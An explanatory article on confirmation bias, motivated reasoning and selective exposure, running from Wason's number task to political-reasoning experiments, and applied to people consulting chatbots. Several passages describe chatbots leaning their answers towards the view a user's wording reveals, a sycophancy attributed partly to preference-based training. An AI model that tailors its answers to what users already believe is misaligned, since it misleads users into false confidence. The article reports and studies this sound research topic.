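# Confirmation bias in how people use AI chatbots

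## What confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and selective exposure mean

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember information in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Francis Bacon complained of it in 1620, and psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since about 1960. Most of that work used number puzzles, interviews with strangers and summaries of research. Chatbots add a new setting, in which a person can type in a half-formed suspicion and, within seconds, read an answer based on how they worded it.

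Take a woman who drinks four cups of coffee a day, sleeps badly and suspects that coffee is bad for her. She decides to ask a chatbot. Her suspicion can enter at five steps:

1. She chooses the source. She might have asked her doctor, or a friend who swears by espresso.
2. She words the question. "Why is coffee bad for you?" presumes an answer that "How does coffee affect health?" leaves open.
3. The chatbot composes the content of the answer, which may lean towards whatever view her wording gave away.
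4. She accepts the answer, or parts of it. She may nod at the paragraph on sleep and quibble with the one that reassures her.
5. She returns to the same tool next time, or tries another.

Four of these are things she does, but the chatbot produces the content of the answer, which can favour her belief even if she has been scrupulous in everything else.

### Three terms that overlap

Nickerson's review of the older experiments, *Confirmation Bias* (1998), reserves the term for "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". A barrister who argues one side on purpose does not have the bias, because she knows what she is leaving out. Nickerson also separates motivated forms, in which people defend a belief they want to keep, from unmotivated ones, in which they have no stake in the matter but still treat the evidence lopsidedly, so the term does not imply a particular cause.

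Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, so the term identifies a cause. Selective exposure is the behaviour of choosing sources or content that agree with one's views over those that disagree. Psychologists call material that agrees with a person's views "congenial".

Confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and selective exposure often occur together, but they can occur separately. Suppose an office manager who never drinks coffee has to write a leaflet about it. The manager half suspects that coffee is unhealthy, types "coffee health risks" into the first search engine available, and becomes more suspicious after seeing a page of risks. This is confirmation bias without motivated reasoning or selective exposure, because the manager has no wish for coffee to be unhealthy and no preferred source. Now suppose a devoted coffee drinker unhappily believes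 that the habit is harmful, but looks for flaws in every study that finds harm. This is motivated reasoning but not confirmation bias, because it goes against what the drinker believes.

Selective exposure is harder to separate from confirmation bias, because choosing sources that agree with a belief is one way of seeking information that favours it. The clearest exception is when someone chooses a source for another reason and it happens to agree with them. For example, a doctor who thinks moderate coffee drinking is harmless may read a medical journal that agrees and skip a wellness site that disagrees, because the journal checks its claims. The doctor would change their view if the journal's evidence changed.

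### Wason's number task

The best-known demonstration of unmotivated confirmation bias is a puzzle that Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave to 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time. Wason told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule about the relation between any three numbers. To discover the rule, the student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said only whether each set fit. Students were told to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If they were wrong, they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

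The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", which is so broad that numbers chosen to fit almost any first idea also fit the rule. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told each time that the numbers conformed, and wrongly announced that two is added each time. She tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced, again wrongly, that the middle number is the mean of the other two. After two more sets, she announced that the differences are equal, which is the same idea in other words. She made a fourth wrong announcement before she tried 1-4-9, which broke her pattern but still conformed, and she then found the rule.

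She collected evidence, but before her first announcement she tested only sets that fit her guess, "add two each time". Any set that fit her guess also fit the true rule, so these tests could not show that the guess was wrong. To rule it out, she needed to try a set that broke her guess but still got a yes, such as 2-4-7.

Six of the 29 students announced the right rule on their first attempt. They had tried eight sets on average, and their mean ratio of sets that conflicted with their stated reasons to sets that fitted them was 1.79. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average, and their mean ratio was 0.24. One student never announced a rule. After Wason told students their rule was wrong, the next set they proposed still fitted that rule in more than half the cases. Retellings of the experiment tend to leave out that 21 of the 29 students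 eventually found the right rule.

The task provides less certain evidence about people's intentions. Nickerson recounts N. E. Wetherick's 1962 objection that the experimenter cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a student who proposes 3-5-7 hopes to support "increasing by two" or is trying to eliminate "even numbers". Wason answered with further data in which many participants showed no grasp of falsification. Jonathan Evans later accepted that people behave this way, but argued that they fail to think of the negative test rather than wanting to confirm anything. His reading seems more natural, since participants had no reason to care whether the answer was "add two".

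### When testing what you expect is sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987) gave a more far-reaching reply in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They described what Wason's students did as a positive test strategy, in which people check a guess by examining cases where they expect to find the property they are looking for. Whether this misleads them depends on how the guess relates to the truth. The table shows this for the guess "increasing by two" under different true rules.

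| Relation of the guess to the true rule | Example of a true rule | Can a set that fits the guess expose the error? | Can a set that breaks the guess expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess lies inside the rule | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 conforms |
| Guess and rule overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 fails | Yes: 4-6-2 conforms |
| Guess surrounds the rule | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 fails | No |
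| Guess and rule share no cases | None here, since 2-4-6 fits both | Yes, every time | Sometimes |
| Guess and rule coincide | Increasing by two | No error to expose | No error to expose |

Wason deliberately designed his task to match the top row. In the third row the positions are reversed, and a student who tried only sets that broke the guess would never discover that it was wrong. Klayman and Ha concluded that "seeking disconfirmation" had been used for two different activities: testing cases that the guess predicts will fail, and testing the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong. These are the same in Wason's task but often differ in other situations.

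For many everyday questions, a positive test is more likely than a negative one to expose an error in a theory. Suppose coffee gives palpitations to 100 people in every 1,000, and someone's theory about who they are also picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. The theory then wrongly includes 40 people and misses another 40 among the remaining 900. Checking someone the theory picks out exposes an error 40% of the time, while checking someone else does so about 4% of the time. Positive tests have this advantage whenever fewer than half of cases have the property and the guess picks out about the right number of them. Wason's students went wrong because their guesses were far narrower than the rule.

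However, Klayman and Ha thought people rely on the strategy by default, without noticing whether the conditions suit it. They also described a separate fault that is easily mistaken for it. In experiments by Mark Snyder and William Swann, participants who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert often chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer that question in much the same way, so the reply reveals little. The problem is that the question assumes the trait, more than that participants looked for extrovert behaviour. "What are the health risks of coffee?" has the same defect. It is a narrow query that presumes a side, and a competent answer will list risks whether or not coffee is harmful on balance. According to search-engine research cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026),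 people often search in this way and do not recognise their queries as biased.

Small changes in framing can help people who mostly test examples they expect to fit their guess. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which the experimenters, instead of answering yes or no, sorted each set into one of two named classes, DAX (increasing) or MED (everything else). Participants tried even fewer sets that they expected to fail, but they did much better because they now had two rules to find and tested examples they expected to fit each one. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the number task to eleven language models of the kind used in chatbots, none newer than 2025. The models also mostly proposed sets that fitted their current guess, so the pattern can apparently occur in a program with no evident stake in the answer. Among the models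 that write out their reasoning before answering, the two-class framing and an instruction to think in opposites raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

### Wanting an answer

Unlike Wason's students, the coffee drinker may care a good deal what the answer is. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion, whichever it is, and directional goals, where a person wants to reach a preferred one. Kunda counted reasoning with either goal as motivated, though the term more commonly suggests only the directional kind.

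Accuracy goals tend to produce more careful thinking. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and considered more alternatives. But wanting to be right helps only people who have a better method available and recognise it as better, and someone who believes in a poor method may apply it more diligently.

In Kunda's account, directional goals work through ordinary thinking. People search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and do not notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. But they also try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot, they give the conclusion up. Kunda wrote that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". In one study, mostly outgoing students who had been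 led to think introversion helps academic success came to rate themselves as less outgoing, though still outgoing.

Kunda's experiments on caffeine closely match the running example. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while heavy and light consumers among the men did not differ. The men presumably held the same background beliefs about caffeine, but the article's claim did not threaten them. The gap among women appeared only when the article described the risks as serious. In a later study with B. R. Sherman, readers who were threatened by the findings rated the research methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still distinguished the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones.

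Kunda also suggested that people's wishes may affect only which question they ask themselves. Someone who hopes to be outgoing asks "Am I outgoing?", and positive testing, as in Wason's puzzle, then brings outgoing moments to mind. Kunda left open whether motives do more than this, for instance by making people persist with one favourable question after another. If they don't, a coffee lover and an indifferent office manager who type the same narrow query will be misled in the same way, and their chat logs won't show which of them wanted the answer.

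### Priors, and when agreement is good evidence

People can also reasonably favour information that agrees with their views when they have good grounds for those views. The standard for judging this is Bayesian updating, which means starting with a probability, called the prior, and changing it according to how much better the evidence fits one hypothesis than another.

Suppose the coffee drinker thinks there is a 60% chance that coffee is harming her. She consults a careful source that answers "harmful" in 80% of cases where coffee does harm and in 20% of cases where it does not, and she gets the answer "harmful". Among 100 people in her position, coffee harms 60, and 48 of them get this answer. Another 8 get it from among the 40 people coffee does not harm. Of the 56 people who get this answer, 48 are being harmed, so her new probability should be 48/56, or about 86%. The rule is shorter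 in odds. Her prior odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, times a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20, or 4, give 6 to 1.

How much an answer should change her confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the answer is if the belief is true with how probable it is if the belief is false. Nickerson reports that people often attend only to the first of these probabilities. Suppose the source picks up her suspicion from her wording and answers "harmful" 90% of the time, whether or not the belief is true. The ratio is then 1, and she should stay at 60%. If she mistakes this source for the careful one, she will go to 86%, and then to 96% after a second "harmful". Batista and Griffiths argue more generally that a perfectly rational user who does not know that a chatbot is selecting examples to suit her guess will grow steadily more confident without getting closer to the truth. Her mistake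 about where the evidence comes from is enough to cause this, even if she has no biased habit of mind and no wish for her guess to be true.

People are also right to let their prior beliefs affect how much they trust an answer. If a chatbot says that decaffeinated coffee has more caffeine than ordinary coffee, a reader who knows otherwise has reason to doubt the rest of the answer. So the fact that people more readily believe answers that suit them does not by itself show bias. Researchers can find it hard to tell reasonable doubt from biased doubt, because the two can look the same from outside. Sherman and Kunda found that readers were about as critical of an implausible claim, that caffeine is good for one's health, as they were of a threatening one.

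### Where the answer comes from

How often a chatbot answers "harmful" when coffee is harmless depends partly on how its developer trained it. The model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This gives it information and fluent language but doesn't train it to be helpful. The developer then trains it on examples of good replies. After that, people compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with that program. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many developers now also use ratings from other AI systems and practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Raters' preferences are an imperfect measure of accuracy because people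 can prefer an answer for being correct, for being clear or for taking their side. Batista and Griffiths trace the over-agreeable manner of chatbots partly to this stage of training.

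## Do people reason towards the conclusions they want?

People tend to judge evidence more harshly when it contradicts what they believe. Researchers have reproduced this finding many times since the 1970s, and few dispute it, but they disagree about the cause. Many attribute it to motivated reasoning, in which people look for faults in evidence that threatens a belief they want to keep. Others reply that someone who was confident in a belief but had no preference about whether it was true would also have grounds to doubt a study that contradicts it. The cause matters for chatbots because good evidence from one should change the mind of someone who is only mistaken, but may not change the mind of someone defending a belief.

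### The death penalty experiment

The best-known experiment is by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. For each study, students read the result first, then a fuller description with criticisms and replies, and rated the study from −8 to 8.

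Supporters of the death penalty rated how well each study had been conducted, giving an average of 1.5 to the one that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, so they rated both poorly but preferred the one that agreed with them. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. By the end, the students who supported the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and those who opposed it reported moving 1.7 points further against. Reading the same mixed evidence had apparently pushed the two groups apart, which psychologists call attitude polarisation.

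The first result has held up well. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, the political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them as 3.2 points better conducted than the one that disagreed, and opponents favored the study on their side by 2.8 points. By their own reports, the two groups' views again moved further apart.

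The second result, polarisation, depends on asking people to report how their own attitudes changed. Guess and Coppock note that no replication has found it by measuring attitudes before and after and taking the difference. In one such study, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues, but saw polarisation only in self-reports. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent. They excluded cases where someone with no real opinion forms a moderate one, which earlier researchers had counted as polarisation.

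A more basic problem is that Lord and colleagues had no comparison group. Every student in their 1979 experiment read one study on each side. To find out how a study affects people's beliefs, researchers need to compare people who happened to read it with similar people who did not.

### Checking unwelcome results more carefully

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, looked at how much evidence people want before they accept a conclusion. They told participants they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants hoping for green waited longer before accepting that nothing would happen.

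In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence from cards, most of them unflattering, and could stop once they had made up their minds. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert writes, in a passage reprinted by Decision Science News, that people who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while people who liked him kept turning cards over, looking for something nice to say.

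Checking unwelcome results more than welcome ones can mislead even a person who weighs each piece of evidence fairly. If you check a bad result three times and a good result once, you will catch a larger share of the false bad results than of the false good ones. But the saliva test does not clearly show that hope caused the extra checking. Healthy young adults have good reason to expect that they have no rare deficiency, so the unwelcome result was also the more surprising one, and it makes sense to recheck a surprising result.

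People treat political arguments similarly. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them and then judge them weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, extended this in two experiments with 126 and 136 politics students at Stony Brook University in New York. Students rated eight arguments about gun control or affirmative action, four on each side. The researchers had taken the arguments from real campaign groups and edited them to be equally complex. They repeatedly told students to set their feelings aside and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students, which should have encouraged them to aim for accuracy.

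Students still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. The effect was clearest among those who felt strongly or knew most about politics, and in most comparisons the least knowledgeable third showed little of it. Knowledgeable students and those with strong views also spent four to seven seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, an increase of 25–50%. When Taber and Lodge asked students in the second experiment to list their thoughts, students listed more for the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of those thoughts were critical.

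Taber and Lodge measured participants' attitudes before and after they read arguments from both sides, and found polarisation. Among those who rated arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third ended up about 27% more extreme. However, the study had no comparison group that read only one side, or nothing.

### Are people who are good with numbers more biased?

If motivated reasoning uses ordinary thinking skills, people with better skills might be better at defending what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this with 1,111 US adults, using a table of results that is easy to misread. One version concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives these numbers for a problem of the same kind:

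| | Crime went up | Crime went down | Share where crime went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. Many people notice that 223 is larger than 107, or larger than 75, and conclude that gun control increases crime, but the shares support the opposite conclusion. Kahan and colleagues could make the correct answer favour either side by swapping the column headings. Other participants saw a similar table about a skin cream and a rash, a topic with no political meaning.

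Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream versions, people with higher numeracy (skill and care in using numbers) did better, whatever their politics. In the gun versions, numeracy helped mostly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. In the researchers' statistical model, highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited them than when it did not. For less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people accept the wrong answer a quick reading suggests if they like it, and otherwise work through the numbers.

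This finding became popular partly because of its discouraging implication that teaching people to reason better could make political disagreement worse. But the 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of 16 points, and later attempts to reproduce it have mostly failed. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found motivated reasoning, but it was no stronger among more numerate people. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, published a guest post disputing whether their study was a convincing replication, and the original researchers argued elsewhere that small convenience samples could not settle the question.

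Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to answer that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 Americans from a representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was good enough, and used the original numbers with five political topics. Numeracy helped people equally whether the correct answer supported their politics or went against them. On gun control, the original topic, the results leaned the opposite way from the original finding. The less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics, and the more numerate half only 2 points. Stagnaro and colleagues counted one earlier independent team that had reproduced the numeracy effect, six that had failed to and three that had found mixed results.

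However, Stagnaro and colleagues found that politics affected accuracy. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side. The gap was 8 points after the researchers adjusted for what people already believed about the policy. This is better evidence for motivated reasoning than the ratings in the death penalty experiment, because participants only had to say what the table showed, and a belief about gun control doesn't change the arithmetic. It isn't conclusive, since people sensibly recheck a sum that gives a surprising answer, and a survey question measures prior beliefs only roughly. The effect also varies by topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans.

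### How someone with no preference could do the same

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, describe a flaw in the two most common designs in this research. In the first, researchers describe the same study to all participants but vary its conclusion. In the second, they present the same policy but vary which party endorses it. These changes are meant to affect only whether people like the information, but a different conclusion may also be more or less plausible given what someone already believes, and an endorsement from a party they trust is a reason to think a policy is good.

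Lord and colleagues had already recognised that people can dismiss evidence without wanting it to be false. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) repeats their example of a cancer specialist who dismisses a news report about a herbal cure. The specialist may well wish that the cure worked, but knows too much to believe it. Kim adds that people's values can have a similar effect. One argument that Taber and Lodge used described the number of small children who die in handgun accidents as "minuscule" compared with other accidental deaths. A supporter of gun control might find this argument weak because they give those deaths more weight, without any wish to defend their side.

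An example shows how much prior beliefs alone can affect reasoning. Suppose that 70% of studies about coffee are sound and the rest are flawed. A sound study reports the truth 90% of the time, while a flawed one does so 50% of the time. Anna thinks there is a 90% chance that moderate coffee drinking is harmless, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Neither cares which is true. Both read a new study that finds coffee harmful.

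Anna can imagine 1,000 studies like this one, with coffee harmless in 900 cases and harmful in 100. Of the 700 sound studies, 630 fall in the harmless cases, and 10% of those (63) wrongly find harm. The other 70 fall in the harmful cases, and 90% of those (also 63) correctly find harm. Of the 300 flawed studies, 150 find harm. That makes 276 studies that find harm, of which 126 are sound, so Anna should now think that this study is 46% likely to be sound. For Ben, the same steps give 574 sound studies out of 724 that find harm, or 79%.

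| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study is sound, before seeing its result | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after seeing its result | 46% | 79% |
| Chance that coffee is harmless, before | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that coffee is harmless, after | 72% | 3% |

If a researcher asked Anna and Ben only to rate the study, they would look just like the students in the death penalty experiment. She thinks the study is probably flawed, and he thinks it is probably good. But both have reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs, and both now think it less likely that coffee is harmless. The study divided each person's odds that coffee is harmless by about 3.5. Anna's went from 9:1 to about 2.5:1, and Ben's from 1:9 to about 1:32.

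Now suppose Anna reads a second, equally reliable study, which finds coffee harmless. This multiplies her odds that coffee is harmless by 3.5 and returns her to 90%. Based on her starting belief, she would judge this study 79% likely to be sound and the first 46% likely. She therefore shows strong biased assimilation but no polarisation. Researchers have usually found the same pattern when they measured attitudes before and after people read the evidence.

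The example shows only that we cannot tell from ratings of evidence whether people reason like Anna. Polarisation would be harder to explain without bias, although Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even this is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence. People may know different things about what a fact means. If a hospital's death rate rises, someone who knows that it has started to accept the sickest patients may reasonably think better of the hospital, while everyone else thinks worse of it.

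A person can also reason correctly from an unreasonable prior. Anna might have reached her 90% prior years ago by believing what she wanted to about coffee. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that people who believe something because they want it to be true respond to new information much like people who believe it on good evidence.

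### Both sides usually move towards the evidence

Anna and Ben changed their beliefs in the same direction, and real people mostly do too. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how many studies on each side of the death penalty question people read, a comparison that Lord and colleagues had lacked. Each study that found a deterrent effect raised liberals' belief in deterrence by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered conservatives' belief by about half a point. People changed their opinion of the death penalty itself much less, which is reasonable, since many people support or oppose it for moral reasons.

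In another of their experiments, people watched videos about the minimum wage. Videos that opposed an increase lowered the wage that Democrats wanted by about $1.40 an hour. Videos that favoured an increase raised the wage that Republicans wanted by about 80 cents, though this estimate was close to zero before the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers and background. Across three experiments, the researchers found no convincing case of people moving away from the evidence. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), Coppock argues from a large collection of survey experiments that people who disagree tend to move in the same direction, by similar and usually small amounts.

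Researchers have also looked for the backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections of politicians' claims on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that reliably backfired. Evidence from outside the laboratory fits this. A video about Partygate, the scandal over lockdown parties in the British government, came out unexpectedly during a national survey. *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (Onishi, 2026) used the timing to study how people reacted, and found that even the governing party's supporters lowered their ratings of the government's performance.

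The effect of evidence may also fade at the same rate whether or not people welcome it. In an experiment on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law that Barack Obama signed, Kim gave people statistics suggesting that the law had either restrained health costs or failed to. Democrats and Republicans both shifted their views towards what the statistics suggested, whether the statistics were strong or weak. After 80 and 160 days, most of the effect had gone, but people had not forgotten the unwelcome statistics any faster than the welcome ones.

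These results are evidence against the idea that facts have no effect on people who don't like them. They are weaker evidence against a milder form of motivated reasoning, in which people accept an unwelcome fact but give it too little weight. When two groups shift their views in the same direction by similar amounts, they still disagree about as much as before.

### Paying people for correct answers

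Some political disagreement in surveys may not reflect what people believe. A Republican might say that the economy did badly under a Democratic president out of party loyalty, even without believing it. John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by offering some respondents a small payment for each correct answer. The payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid people a smaller amount for admitting they did not know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna likewise found in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015) that incentives for accuracy reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy.

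The effect of paying for "don't know" answers suggests that many people had no firm belief about the fact in question and gave the answer that made their party look good. Payment might also make people try harder to be accurate and remember facts they would otherwise have ignored. In that case, their unpaid answers were sincere but influenced by what they wanted to be true. Or people may give the answer they guess the researchers will count as correct. In each case, unpaid answers can overstate how far apart people's beliefs are.

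### Experiments that try to isolate the wish

Defenders of motivated reasoning can point to 51 experiments, combined in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2019), in which people judged the same information more favourably when it supported their politics than when it challenged them. The average correlation was about 0.25, which is moderate for this kind of research, and it was nearly the same for liberals and conservatives. Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed both that the two sides are equally biased and that such experiments measure bias at all. The example of Anna and Ben illustrates the second objection. Combining the experiments gives a more precise estimate of how differently people judge the evidence, but if prior beliefs could explain the difference in each experiment, they could explain the average too.

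A better way to separate desires from prior beliefs is to change what people want without changing what they know. Kunda's caffeine experiments came close, since men and women read the same article and it threatened only the women. Little and Nunnari describe a neater design by the economist Michael Thaler, in which participants first estimate a number, choosing a value they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message, from a source that may or may not be reliable, that the true number is higher or lower than their estimate. Since both seemed equally likely, the message should not affect how much they trust the source. Participants still trusted messages more when these supported what they wanted to believe, which prior beliefs can't easily explain. The drawback is that people rarely get information in this form.

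In a second experiment, with 4,506 participants, Kim tried to change people's motives directly. Kim randomly assigned some partisans to write about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, and others to write about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. They then read messages about the health law that were either polite or included insults such as "idiotic". When people had criticised their own party and the message was polite, favourable information raised support for the law by 4 percentage points among Democrats and 6 points among Republicans. The same polite message had no effect on Republicans who had written about disliking the Democrats.

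The two groups of Republicans were assigned at random, so they should have had the same knowledge and values on average. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that hostility makes people resist unwelcome facts. The hostility could still have worked partly by changing beliefs. Listing the other party's faults reminds people of reasons to distrust its claims, and a writer who insults people may reasonably seem less reliable. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that nobody has yet manipulated motives alone.

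Little and Nunnari instead tested for motivated reasoning by varying the order of information. The order in which you learn two facts shouldn't affect your final belief. But if the first fact gives you a reason to want a certain conclusion, it may change how you read the second. In one experiment, people learned which politicians had endorsed a real ballot proposition, either before or after they read reasons for and against it. Their own party's endorsement affected them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, and they found reasons that matched the endorsement more persuasive. Both are standard signs of motivated reasoning. But the order made no difference, so the endorsement did not seem to distort how they read the reasons.

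In the second experiment, the researchers removed the party labels and randomly assigned people to argue for or against the proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Everyone saw the same kind of information and had to argue, so the extra difference seems to come from reading with a side to defend. The side was assigned at random, so it need not have been one that people already favoured.

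Together, these experiments make it likely that motivated reasoning is real but happens less often than the early research suggested. It appears when people are arguing or when someone provokes them, and it is hard to detect when they calmly read a civil message. Prior beliefs could explain much of the harsh judgement recorded in the classic experiments.

### What carries over to chatbots

Researchers often ask people to rate chatbot answers, and these ratings have the same weakness as ratings of death penalty studies. Low marks for an answer that contradicts users do not show that they wanted to hear something else. Researchers need to ask what people believe beforehand, randomly vary which answer they receive, and measure their beliefs again afterwards. A user may call an answer poor and still be persuaded by it, as Anna was.

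The same point applies when developers train chatbots on people's preferences. If most raters are confident of something false, they will reasonably suspect that a correct answer is wrong and mark it down, even if they have no wish to be flattered. A chatbot trained on those ratings will learn to repeat the mistake. Asking raters to be fair would not help, but giving them a way to check the facts might.

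The tone of a counterargument may matter a good deal. Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, had a language model write arguments against the political positions that each participant cared about most. Velez's essay about the project, *The Fairest Test*, reports that mild arguments made people less certain of their views, while vitriolic ones made their views more extreme. This matches what Kim found with human-written messages. Chatbots are usually polite, so the evidence they present should mostly be able to change people's views. Argyle et al. (2025) also found that AI-written messages opposing people's views changed their attitudes.

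The user's goal may also matter. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot proposition resembles the people in Little and Nunnari's first experiment, while someone who wants help winning an argument about it resembles those in the second. The second user might read the same facts in a more one-sided way, even if they only picked their side that morning for a school debate. None of these experiments tested this with a chatbot.

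The biggest difference is that participants in most of these experiments read what the researchers gave them, whereas a chatbot user can ask again. Ditto and Lopez's saliva test is the closest parallel to asking again. Suppose coffee is harming a woman who loves it, and a chatbot would correctly tell her so 80% of the time. If she asks once, she has a 20% chance of false reassurance. If she asks up to three times and stops as soon as she likes the answer, that chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A real chatbot's answers to the same question would probably vary less than this calculation assumes, but she can also reword the question each time.

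## Choosing a source that agrees, from newspapers to chatbots

A woman who dislikes a chatbot's answer about coffee can reword the question or ask a different chatbot. She could also start with a chatbot she expects to agree with her. Psychologists call this kind of choice selective exposure, and they studied it for half a century before chatbots became popular. Most of them let people choose among articles or speeches and counted how often people chose ones that supported their own views.

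### Laboratory experiments

In a typical experiment, participants first state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty. The researcher then offers them a list of titles or summaries, half of which support their view. In an early example from 1961, mothers said whether they thought genes or environment mattered more in a child's development, and then overwhelmingly chose to hear a speech that agreed with them.

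Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined the results of 91 such studies. People moderately preferred information that agreed with their existing views, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.36. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* converts this to 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one. Dolores Albarracín said of the same result to the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to look at the other side about one time in three.

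The preference varies a lot with the circumstances, which may be why earlier reviewers disagreed about whether it existed. In 1965, Freedman and Sears reviewed 14 research reports and found that laboratory experiments contradicted the expected preference as often as they confirmed it. By 2009, Hart and colleagues had enough studies to compare conditions. People favoured their own side more when they felt committed to their view, when it touched on their values, when they were closed-minded and when the information on offer was high-quality. They favoured it less when they had just read something that supported their view. In a 1981 experiment, participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract, then had to read arguments either for or against their decision. Those given opposing arguments chose their next reading more one-sidedly.

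The preference reversed when opposing information was useful for an upcoming task. People who expected to debate an issue chose more of the other side's material, because they would have to answer it, while people who expected to write an essay defending their view chose more of their own side's.

Hart and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their views were less selective about their sources. This fits the idea that people avoid opposing information because it threatens them, since a confident person has less to fear. It counts against the idea that people choose congenial sources only because they reasonably think them more reliable. If that were so, the most confident people would be the most selective, because they would have the best grounds for ignoring the other side. But some of the studies of confidence measured general anxiety, and others gave participants false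 feedback about their ability to judge well, which isn't the same as asking how sure they are that a particular claim is true.

People favoured their own side more when the information was good, even though someone who wants to be right should most want to see strong opposing evidence. This result is also suggestive, but good information on their own side was more worth reading too.

Researchers usually explain selective exposure to news by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they notice that their beliefs conflict with each other or with new information. Metzger et al. object more generally that none of the studies they considered had measured whether news that challenges people's attitudes makes them feel this discomfort. People might choose an outlet that agrees with them for other reasons, such as believing it more.

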